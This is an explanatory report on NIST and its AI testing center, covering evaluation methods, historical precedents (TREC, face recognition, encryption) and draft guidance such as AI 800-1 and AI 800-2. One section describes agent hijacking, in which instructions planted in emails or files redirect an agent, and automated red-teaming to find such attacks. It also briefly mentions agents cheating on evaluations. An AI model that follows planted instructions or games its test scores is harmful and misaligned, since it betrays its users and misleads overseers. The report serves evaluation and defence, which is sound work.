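# The role of NIST and the US AI Safety Institute in developing and promoting evaluation frameworks for foundation models

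## What are NIST and the AI Safety Institute, and what is an evaluation framework?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It contains a small unit that tests artificial intelligence models and writes guidance on how others should test them. The Commerce Department announced this unit in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), relaunched it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Because its name has changed, the unit is called "the center" here.

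The center mostly tests foundation models. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, such as text from much of the internet, and they or their customers can then adapt it to many tasks. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are the best-known example. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time.

These models are hard to measure because they are so general. A thermometer measures only temperature, so a laboratory can check it against a known value. Nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask of a language model, so testers have to choose what to examine, and two careful testers may choose differently. An evaluation framework is a documented method for deciding what to test in a model, how to test it, and how to analyze and report the results.

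### A measurement agency

NIST's stated mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. In its strategy for American technology leadership, NIST traces that mission to the Constitution, which empowers Congress to "fix the Standard of Weights and Measures". The agency calibrates instruments, keeps time, supplies reference materials that laboratories use to check their equipment, and publishes many technical guidelines.

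NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot license an AI model, order a company to hand one over for testing, or fine anyone who ignores its advice. A NIST document becomes compulsory only when Congress, a regulator, or a customer's contract requires it.

The center does only part of NIST's work on AI. The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), one of the agency's standing research laboratories, does much of the rest. It produces the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. NIST (2026) set out the aims of each group in slides for its outside advisory committee in March 2026. ITL aims to change how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems and to help organizations make informed decisions about using them. One of its programs, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, helps organizations evaluate their own systems and judge the good and bad effects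 of using them. Another, GenAI, evaluates systems that generate text, images, video and code, and also covers deepfakes.

The center's aims in the same slides differ in emphasis and include spreading AI through the US economy, tracking competition with China, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Its staff run automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. They also assess models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, examine new Chinese models soon after release, and attack AI agents to see how well they resist. An agent is a system in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks, such as reading and answering a user's email.

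A hospital that wants to check a diagnostic tool would more likely find help in ITL's work, while the center handles questions such as whether the newest Chinese model can assist a cyberattack. Their work overlaps, though. Both study the security of agents. In November 2026 NIST's cybersecurity program, which is separate from the center, released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that concentrates on agents (NIST, 2026). Both also write about evaluation in general. NIST announced a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August. TEVV is the agency's abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation, meaning all the ways of checking that a system does what it should. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as a four-stage method that organizations can use to build their own assessments instead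 of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

### Three names and two mandates

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, the department's work under the order involved several of its bureaus and combined reporting requirements with voluntary measures. The department announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) the same week. MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* lists the institute's founding tasks: to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content through watermarks, and to provide testing environments where researchers could evaluate emerging risks and address known impacts.

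In May 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set out a fuller program for the new institute. It rested on two principles, which NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* reports as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". Her department thought the field lacked standardized metrics for frontier models, had underdeveloped testing methods, and had little coordination within or between countries. AISI was to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support the institutions working on it, including a network of similar institutes abroad.

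President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned AISI into CAISI. National security, he complained in U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, had too long served as a cover for censorship and regulation. As a complaint about AISI this is a loose fit, since AISI never had the power to regulate anyone. But the statement also gave the center a new mandate. It was to be industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems, with six tasks. They still stand on the center's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*:

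1. Develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. Here the center is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
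3. Assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
4. Assess the security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence that may come with using adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors or means of access that an outsider can exploit.
5. Coordinate with other parts of government, among them the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, both to develop evaluation methods and to carry out evaluations.
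6. Represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and work with NIST staff to secure American dominance of international standards.

Much of AISI remains in this list. The center is still part of NIST, and it still writes voluntary guidance and tests models with their developers' cooperation. Its foreign ties also continued. AISI tested a model jointly with its British counterpart before the model's release, and NIST's news list for the center shows the two bodies working together again in 2026. The news list also includes a set of key practices from the international network, now called a network for AI measurement, evaluation and science.

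The center's mandate is no longer organized around safety and no longer includes a broad interest in AI's known impacts. It also omits the earlier task of authenticating AI-generated content, although NIST still evaluates deepfake detection tools elsewhere. Nearly all the additions concern rivalry between states: examining adversaries' models, tracking which country is ahead, and opposing foreign rules.

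Observers disagreed about how much this changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", in a statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

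The center's later work partly supports both views. Its drafts on how to run benchmarks and analyze the results could have come from AISI with little change. But it also evaluated how far models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, advance Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is harder to imagine under the old mandate. It seems that the methods carried over, while the choice of models and risks to study shifted.

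The second renaming changed much less. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in the executive branch's correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The center's six tasks changed only in wording. "AI" became "SI", and two mentions of the Information Technology Laboratory became "NIST staff".

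In the technology industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the government's term has no such threshold. The order borrows the definition of artificial intelligence already in the US Code, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A simple sales-forecasting program would qualify. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey reads the order as changing the government's language but not the law, because statutes keep the term AI and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. The law could still change, since the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislation on the terminology.

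As a result, NIST's publications use two vocabularies for one subject. By the day after the order, NIST had retitled its general AI page, online since 2017, as *Super intelligence*. Document numbers have also changed. The center's draft on benchmarks, from before the order, is NIST AI 800-2, while its November 2026 draft on uplift is NIST SP 2400-801.

### Ways of testing a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems with an automatic check of each answer. Because the tasks stay the same, anyone can run them on a new model and compare scores. However, published tasks may end up in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Testers can avoid this by keeping the tasks private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which the agency unveiled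 in July 2026, grades models on exclusive data.

In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make the system misbehave. They drop approaches that fail and refine those that work, which makes red-teaming good at finding weaknesses that no one had thought to include in a benchmark. The results are hard to compare across models because a more skilled or patient team will find more weaknesses.

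Unlike the other two methods, an uplift study directly shows whether a model makes a person more dangerous or more productive. It compares what people achieve with the model to what similar people achieve with other resources, such as a search engine. A model could answer hard biology questions perfectly and still provide little uplift if a determined novice could have found the same answers elsewhere. The center's first draft guidance on such studies, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 2027.

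Post-deployment monitoring means watching a system after its release, when people may use it in ways the testers did not foresee. NIST lists as an open research question how well evaluations before deployment predict a system's functionality, risk and impacts afterward. It also warns that people sometimes generalize results beyond the test setting without justification.

### One evaluation taken apart

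The center's work on agent hijacking shows how many decisions go into a result. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in material it will read, such as an email or a shared document, which the agent then follows as if they came from its user. To study this, the center's staff built an office suite modeled on Google Workspace and, according to NIST's March slides, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files.

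Evaluators have to start with the risk they want to measure. The question "Can outsiders hijack this agent?" is too vague to test until someone decides which harms count, such as leaking or deleting a file, and whether the result should describe a typical attack or the best attack a capable adversary could find.

The next step is to create the tasks. Each needs an ordinary job for the agent, like summarizing the week's mail, and a malicious instruction that the agent will come across while doing it. The thousands of generated files matter because an agent that resists attack in a nearly empty mailbox might not resist in a cluttered one.

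The next component is prompting and tools, which covers the instructions the agent receives, the programs it can use, how long it may work, and which defenses are switched on. These settings can affect the result more than the property being tested does. For example, an agent without permission to send email can't leak a file by email, so it would score well even if the underlying model were easy to trick.

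A fixed list of attacks is easy to repeat, but the center believes that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand an attacker who adapts. For this evaluation, its staff therefore built an automated red-teaming system that uses evolutionary search, in which a program tries many attacks, keeps the more successful ones, varies them and tries again. The evaluation then measures how much effort it takes to break each model.

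Scoring requires a rule for what counts as a successful attack. The rule must cover cases such as an agent that drafts the harmful email but never sends it. A program can check whether a message was sent, but subtler outcomes need a human or another model as judge. In other evaluations, agents complicate scoring by cheating, which means getting a higher score in a way the test's designers did not intend. The center has published research on this problem.

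Analysis turns a set of successes and failures into a claim. Suppose an attack works on one try in ten, and each try is independent. An attacker with 20 tries then has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, of succeeding at least once. Both 10 percent and 88 percent are correct summaries of the same agent, but they give readers very different impressions. A framework has to specify which figure to compute and how to express the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of trials.

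Finally, the report has to describe the model version, settings, attacks and scoring rule in enough detail for others to check and repeat the work. In security, this detail carries a risk, because a full account of the strongest attacks would also help attackers. The center publicly released its improved code for hijacking evaluations.

The draft guidance in NIST AI 800-2 groups decisions like these into three stages. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarizes them as defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The draft is a framework for only one kind of evaluation, automated benchmarks of language models and agents.

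### Guidelines, standards, benchmarks and regulations

These four are easy to confuse, partly because people use "standard" loosely for all of them. NIST AI 800-2 is a guideline, a document in which NIST itself recommends practices after inviting public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its purpose as furthering the "voluntary adoption" of consistent practices.

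Following a voluntary standard is also optional unless a law, contract or purchaser requires it, but the standard's authority comes from agreement among the participants in a standards organization, many of them companies. A January 2026 report from NIST describes the American approach to standards as "private sector-led". NIST can still contribute text. Its staff are preparing "zero drafts", early texts that they intend to submit to standards organizations after outsiders have commented. One of these is NIST's *Outline* for a standard on AI testing, which will remain a proposal unless a standards organization agrees to it.

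A benchmark is a tool for measuring a model. A guideline may explain how to choose a benchmark, and a standard may specify how to run it. But a score of 70 percent doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to release unless someone has set a threshold.

A regulation is a binding rule issued by an authority with legal power, and those who break it face penalties. NIST issues no regulations for AI, and the center's mandate gives it no power to do so. But a government department may write a NIST guideline into its purchasing terms, which makes the guideline binding for the companies that sign, while it remains optional for everyone else.

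## Why give this work to a standards body?

NIST cannot compel anyone, so the case for putting AI evaluation there is mostly economic. Many people would benefit from good tests of foundation models, but no single company has enough reason to pay for them.

### The public-good argument

Developers usually publish the first scores for a new model themselves, after choosing the tests, the prompts, the number of attempts and the results to report. These choices can make the scores misleading even when the developer is honest. If engineers spend a week tuning the setup for their own model and an hour on a competitor's, their own will probably look better.

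The same choices make it hard to compare scores from different companies. Suppose one developer lets its model search the web during a test and another does not. A ten-point gap between the two models might come entirely from the search tool, and a buyer who sees only the scores couldn't tell.

A shared test would make models easier to compare, but only if someone keeps the questions out of training data, replaces those that no longer distinguish between models, and runs every model in the same way. This work costs money, and most of the benefit goes to people other than whoever pays for it.

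Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, attribute underinvestment in shared test data to a market failure. A firm that builds the data pays the full cost but captures only part of the value, so it invests less than would be best for society. Suppose a secret test suite costs $5 million and is worth $1 million to each of ten developers. Together they would gain $10 million, but none of them would build it alone. Rowe and colleagues also describe a coordination problem, in which firms that work separately develop incompatible methods and can't verify each other's claims. Even if one developer paid for the whole suite, its competitors would have to be evaluated on a test owned by a rival, which they would have good reason not to trust.

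A public agency can hold the test data without competing against the companies it tests. It can bring those companies together to agree on methods, and publish the methods for anyone to use, including small firms and other governments. It can also draw on classified knowledge of threats. A developer can't easily write a test for whether its model reveals nuclear weapons secrets, because it generally has no access to the right answers. The center can ask the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies for help.

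This only shows that some trusted, publicly funded body should do the work. A university or a nonprofit could also keep test questions secret. The reason to choose NIST in particular is that it has done similar work before, so the case for it depends heavily on how similar that work was.

### Text retrieval

In 1990 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, asked NIST to build a collection of about a million documents for testing search software. NIST says this was 100 times larger than any other publicly accessible text database at the time. Donna Harman, the NIST researcher who built the collection, persuaded DARPA to share it and proposed a workshop where research groups could compare their techniques. The workshop became the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which drew 22 groups in 1992 and 73 groups from 23 countries in 2025 (Soboroff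 and Awad, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, 2026).

To score a search engine in TREC, NIST needs to know which documents are relevant to each query, but nobody can read a million documents for every query. NIST therefore pools the documents that the competing systems rank highest. Its assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, judge only the pool, and the scoring treats everything outside it as irrelevant. This could be unfair to a system that finds relevant documents that no other system finds. Soboroff and Awad describe a check on an early collection, in which a researcher removed the relevant documents that only the system under test had contributed. Including those documents raised a system's score by 0.5 percent on average and 3.5 percent at most. The pool was good enough for a fair comparison when enough varied systems took part.

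Search software improved quickly in TREC's early years. One university team's system improved its results by 20 to 25 percent a year. Rowe and colleagues, whose study NIST commissioned, estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners spent on TREC up to 2009 brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. This estimate is rough because it comes from asking researchers how much they valued TREC, and only 93 respondents were based in the United States, two-thirds of them at universities. But TREC cost about $29 million in total over 19 years, so even much smaller benefits would have justified it.

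Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on retrieval, but told Rowe and colleagues that its influence on web search had faded from the early 2000s. By then, search companies were working with far larger document sets than TREC could offer. The leading AI developers could outgrow a public testing program in the same way. None of them appears in TREC's 2025 list of participants, which consists mostly of universities and research institutes.

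The other difficulty is technical. Once an assessor has judged a document, researchers can reuse that judgment to score any future system that retrieves the same document. But a language model writes a new answer each time, so the old judgments don't carry over. Soboroff and Awad call the current methods for grading such answers labor-intensive and say they leave no reusable test collection.

### Face recognition

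NIST's face recognition tests come closer to testing commercial AI products. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, covered 203 algorithms from 51 companies and one university, which they considered a substantial majority of the industry. The main data were 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people, mostly police mugshots. Developers submitted compiled software that ran on NIST's computers, so NIST could test it without showing them the photos or learning their methods.

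NIST (2018) found that the share of searches that failed to return a matching photo fell from 5 percent in 2010 to 4 percent in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. The tests probably didn't cause most of this improvement, which NIST attributes to the industry's adoption of convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning suited to images. But the tests, which named each developer and ranked the results, showed buyers that older software was now badly out of date and that products still differed widely. Companies evidently found the testing useful, because they asked for more of it. NIST had run the tests every two to four years, but from 2017 it let developers submit algorithms at any time, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

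A correct answer is much easier to define in face recognition than for a chatbot, since two photos either show the same person or they don't. Even so, a good test score may not mean good performance in use. In *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) cite an independent review of the London police's trials of live face recognition, which could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. They also describe how Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after the software misidentified him from a poor-quality surveillance image. Grother and colleagues had excluded video and live systems, such as border gates, from their test. Their results may well have been right for the photos they used and still have made buyers too confident about using the software with blurry images from a shop camera.

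NIST also ran the algorithms on its own computers, which let it keep the mugshots to itself. But a frontier model usually runs on its developer's servers, so a tester who sends it secret questions is sending them to the company under test. To get the same protection, the center needs either a copy of the model or an agreement about what the developer may record.

### Encryption and cybersecurity

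NIST's encryption competitions tested designs through public attempts to break them, so they needed no secret test data. In 1997 the agency invited designs for a new cipher, and cryptographers from around the world submitted 15 candidates and then tried to break each other's. NIST chose Rijndael, by two Belgian researchers, and published it in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard, which now protects much of the world's internet traffic. It later used the same approach to find encryption that can resist quantum computers, and issued the first of those standards in 2024. One candidate, SIKE, had reached the fourth round when two researchers broke it in 2022 with about an hour of computing on a single processor core.

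This is probably NIST's most impressive achievement in the area, and the one that transfers least well to foundation models. A cipher is a short public specification that stays the same for decades, and cryptographers largely agree on what counts as breaking it. Developers of frontier models usually keep the internal details secret and release a new model within months, and people disagree about which behaviors count as failures. The practice of rewarding outsiders for finding weaknesses does transfer.

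NIST's record in encryption also includes a serious failure. In 2006 its guidance included a random number generator that the National Security Agency had promoted. The next year, outside researchers showed that whoever had chosen the generator's constants could have kept a secret means of predicting its output. NIST did not advise against using it until 2013, after press reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks. An agency that works closely with intelligence services gains expertise from them, but outsiders have to wonder whose interests its guidance serves. Publishing methods in full reduces this problem, but that isn't possible for classified tests.

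The Cybersecurity Framework is a different kind of precedent because it involves no testing by NIST. President Obama ordered NIST to create it in 2013, and NIST released it a year later after holding public workshops with companies, researchers and government agencies. The framework organizes security work under headings such as protecting systems, detecting attacks and recovering from them, and points to existing standards for the details. It gave engineers, executives and insurers a common vocabulary. It was voluntary, but in 2017 President Trump required federal agencies to use it.

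NIST could write the framework quickly because it could draw on companies' decades of security practice. Practice in evaluating foundation models is much less settled. The framework also describes what an organization should do, not how well a particular product performs. It is therefore a good precedent for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework but a weak one for the center's tests.

Both TREC and the face recognition tests belong to the Information Technology Laboratory. The center is part of the same agency and can draw on the laboratory's methods and some of its reputation, but it didn't build this record itself.

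### Two newer programs

The laboratory has since started two programs that apply its approach to current AI. Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) examines what happens when people use an application. The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) scores software on data its developers have never seen, which is an older specialty of NIST.

NIST's Mark Przybocki told GovCIO Media & Research that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient" (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). ARIA therefore tests an application at three levels: model testing with a fixed set of prompts, red-teaming, and field testing, in which people use the application for an ordinary purpose. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil et al., 2025) describes a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven applications.

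The pilot used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. In one, the application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which stood for protecting private or dangerous information. In another, it planned meals around a user's dietary needs, which stood for the risks of personalization, such as harmful bias. In the last, testers tried to get a travel planner to invent places and routes, because models sometimes state false information with confidence. These substitutes let NIST use ordinary volunteers and publish its materials. But the pilot didn't test whether results on the harmless tasks predict results on the dangerous ones, and they may not. A model that readily gives away a plot might still refuse to explain how to make a toxin, because its developer has trained it much more heavily to refuse the second request.

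Even plot spoilers were difficult to grade. The pilot's annotators reviewed 508 dialogues across the three tasks, and in 111 of their 964 initial risk ratings they couldn't determine whether the application had violated a rule (NIST, 2025). NIST combined the annotators' ratings with the testers' impressions into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. One meal-planning application scored 6.30 in model testing but only 2.80 in field testing, so someone who had run only the fixed prompts would have thought it much riskier. In each of the three examples NIST gives, the overall score equals the highest score from the three levels of testing, so this application's overall score was also 6.30.

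NIST warns that these scores can't be compared across the examples, because each involves a different application and task. This is a limitation, since comparison was one of the main reasons to involve a public body. For now, ARIA is mostly research into how to measure. In September 2026, NIST published ARIA's next product, a planning manual for evaluators who want to use the same approach.

AITE prioritizes comparing models. NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. An organization can contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. A developer can submit a model and see how it compares with others on data that could not have been in its training set. This is a sensible answer to the public-good problem because each side gets something it would struggle to obtain alone. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests.

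It launched with three, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes:

- **Quantum science (641 trials).** The model looks at a measurement from a quantum dot, a tiny semiconductor structure that can hold single electrons. It has to estimate the probability that the image shows one dot, two dots or none.
- **Genomics (10,000 trials).** The model sees an image of a small region of a genome and a list of genetic variants. It has to decide whether the list is entirely correct.
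- **Public safety (3,000 trials).** The model sees three frames from a video and has to say whether they show evidence of a public safety event.

In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed a single entry, an unnamed "Example Model 1" that NIST had used to try out the system. Its average error rate in genomics was 0.56, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.57. If this is the plain average of the two possible error rates, as the name suggests, guessing at random would score about 0.50, so the model did slightly worse than that. The test therefore isn't too easy for at least one recent model, but nobody can yet use AITE to choose between products.

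NIST's *FAQs* also caution against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Three image tasks can't show much about a general-purpose model. TREC and the face recognition tests became valuable because most of the relevant researchers or companies joined, and AITE will need the same participation.

### Is it too early?

Some people object that the science of evaluation is too young for standards. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) cites a definition under which standards should be based on the "consolidated results of science, technology, and experience". There are few such results for foundation models. Lane writes that AI standards development is still in its early stages and often lags behind the technology, particularly for generative AI. In its own NIST review of how to monitor AI after release, the center describes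 the field's best practices, validated methods and common terminology as nascent.

An early standard could do lasting damage if the test it specifies is weak. Once buyers ask for a particular score, developers will train their models to achieve it, and companies that have paid to comply will resist changes to the standard. Insurers and courts may treat a pass as proof of reasonable care. Lane also notes that governments can use technical standards to keep foreign competitors out of a market.

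NIST essentially replies that its documents are provisional. The center's guidelines go through public drafts, and the agency's "zero drafts" are explicitly preliminary. NIST says in its outline for a standard on AI testing that it will consider late comments for later versions. It has also revised the Cybersecurity Framework twice, which is encouraging.

Standards bodies can be slow to revise their standards, though. The Advanced Encryption Standard replaced the Data Encryption Standard, which dated from 1977. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found one of the older standard's keys in less than three days, but NIST didn't withdraw that standard until 2005. Foundation models change much faster than ciphers, so with a similar delay, a test would be useless long before it was withdrawn.

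Without official guidance, researchers also settle on weak tests. Grother and colleagues discuss Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular academic benchmark for face recognition that posed an easy task. A larger benchmark that followed, Megaface, mainly measured how often the right face came first in a list, but most large-scale uses need a very low rate of false matches. No government had required anyone to use either benchmark. Waiting for the science to mature would leave habits like these in place.

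The objection seems strong against official pass marks and requiring one particular test, but weak against guidance on how to run and report tests. Asking evaluators to state the model version, the number of attempts and the uncertainty seems unlikely to entrench a bad benchmark and, if anything, would make its faults easier to spot.

### Other homes for the work

A regulator with legal powers could compel a developer to take part in testing, which NIST cannot do. Drug companies submit trial results to the US Food and Drug Administration because they can't sell a new drug without its approval. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission power to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their providers. If the main worry is that the most reckless company will skip testing, there is a very good argument for a regulator, because a voluntary program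 can't make that company take part.

But a regulator still needs valid tests, and may find them harder to develop. Rowe and colleagues credit TREC with creating an atmosphere in which researchers discussed specific failures, which they say is uncommon even among academics. Companies will probably be less open with an agency that can fine them for what it learns. This is a reason to have different people develop the measurements and enforce the rules, but it isn't an argument against enforcement.

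The UK gave this work to a research institute, which its government founded as the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It belongs to the science and technology ministry and is neither a regulator nor a standards body. The best case for this model starts from the same fact as the premature-standards objection, that nobody yet knows how to test for many of the most serious risks. Researchers who can invent new tests are therefore the scarce resource, and an institute built around them can change direction without first seeking agreement from industry. The UK institute also has a much larger budget than the center, and it has released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use.

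A research institute may be worse than a standards body at the dull parts of measurement, such as repeating the same test for 20 years so that the results remain comparable. It also has no established route for turning its methods into international standards. The center is in some ways a compromise, a small research institute inside a standards agency. It can draw on NIST's experience, but it must fit its work into an organization that usually moves more slowly than AI develops.

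Licensed private auditors could add the staff that government bodies lack. Audit firms can pay competitive salaries, specialize in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, and grow as more companies need testing. The government would then only have to license the auditors and check their work. But a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, as companies have sometimes done with accountants and credit rating agencies. Licensing helps only if the government is willing to revoke the licenses of lenient auditors.

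Private auditors also need standards to audit against, so this approach would increase demand for NIST's work. The agency already has such an arrangement for encryption products. NIST and its Canadian partner set the requirements, accredited private laboratories test the products, and US federal agencies may buy only those that pass. The government partners still review the laboratories' reports before issuing a certificate, and vendors have often waited more than a year for one, by which time a frontier model could be obsolete.

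## How does NIST guidance come about, and what gives it force?

NIST can't order anyone to follow its guidance on AI, so it has to write documents that companies and government agencies will choose to use. It publishes drafts of most of them for comment, and the companies it hopes to influence often respond at length. Commenting probably makes them more willing to accept the final text, but it also gives them a good deal of influence over it.

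### From request to final text

Work on NIST guidance often begins with an instruction from Congress or the president. NIST may then publish a request for information, a list of questions that anyone can answer, before its staff draft the guidance. It did this in December 2023 for the tasks in President Biden's executive order.

A workshop lets NIST staff hear from many people at once. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended one on AI incidents, which include attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse or malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the event almost six months later. The report mostly records participants' views and lists an update to NIST's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents as future work, so any new guidance will take longer.

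Staff next release an initial public draft and invite written comments. They revise the text, issue a second draft if the changes are large, and then publish a final version. The order can vary. For a document on applying the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, NIST consulted a community of more than 6,500 people before releasing a preliminary draft, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and scheduled a workshop midway through the comment period. In that draft, NIST also asked for disclosure of relevant patent claims. Without such a request, a company could encourage the agency to recommend its patented technique and later demand payment from everyone who used it.

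Some documents mainly supply vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks on AI systems and defines the terms, so that later standards and practice guides can use the same language. Shared terms matter because two testers who mean different things by "data poisoning" can't combine their results.

The current administration's "priority is speed", NIST's Victoria Pillitteri said in Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), "so that means everything does have to move faster." Guidance on AI goes out of date quickly, but shorter comment periods would favor companies with full-time policy staff over university groups and volunteer projects, which need longer to respond to a technical draft.

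### What the first draft of AI 800-1 asked

NIST AI 800-1 shows how much a document can change during drafting, and that it may never be finalized. The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), in July 2024. Biden's order had defined a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The draft covered only deliberate misuse, such as building weapons, attacking computer systems, or generating sexual images of children. It left bias and false statements to other guidance.

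AISI organized its advice under seven objectives, which roughly follow a model from planning to public use. To address the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, a developer would first write a threat profile that names the likely attacker, the task, and the abilities the attacker would need from the model. Before training, it would estimate those abilities from similar existing models and decide how much risk was unacceptable. It would secure the model against theft, then test it. If the risk was still too high, it would modify, delay or cancel the release. After release, it would watch for misuse, promise not to sue outside researchers who acted in good faith, pay people who reported weaknesses, and publish regular reports.

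Nobody can safely test a model by having it help build a weapon, so AISI suggested proxy tasks that are similar but harmless. It also suggested starting with cheap tests that are easier than the dangerous task. If the model fails one, it probably can't do the harder task, and the developer may be able to stop there. If it passes, the developer has learned fairly little and needs a more expensive test. AISI warned that even a good measurement of ability may not predict harm well, since an attacker may also need equipment, materials and a way to distribute the weapon.

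The draft left the most important decision, the threshold for unacceptable risk, to each developer. Two companies could therefore follow every recommendation and still release models, one much more dangerous than the other.

### The objections

Many of the complaints concerned open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download and modify the model. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI, objected that AISI wanted developers to monitor use and withdraw access. Open-weight developers can do neither once other people run the model on their own computers. Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* also described the draft as focused on closed developers in big technology companies.

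Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, went further and called several practices "flatly hostile" to open models. He contrasted the draft with a report that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, released four days later. That agency found too little evidence to decide whether restrictions on open weights were justified. It recommended weighing marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what closed models and other technologies already pose, against the added benefits. Jung thought the two positions were irreconcilable and asked for separate guidance on open and closed models.

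The conflict was smaller than Jung claimed. AISI had already asked developers to compare a model's help with the other tools available to an attacker, which is most of what marginal risk means. Jung wrote that the draft mentioned weighing benefits only in a footnote on the last page, but in its advice on setting risk thresholds, AISI also told developers to weigh them. The draft also included some separate advice for cases where the model weights were already public. Jung's practical complaint was still a good one, because an appendix suggested rolling a model back to an earlier version after misuse, which developers can't do to copies that people have already downloaded.

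Other critics thought AISI was asking for methods that didn't exist yet. The trade association SIIA (2024) wanted AISI to label a practice "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance was available. It also worried that detailed public reports on misuse risk could guide attackers. The AI Alliance argued that developers can't foresee every use, since a tool that summarizes a restaurant's lunch menu carries different risks from one that summarizes terrorist threats. It wanted the companies that build and run such tools to share the responsibility. ICLE, a law and economics research center, found AISI's overall approach to risk too restrictive.

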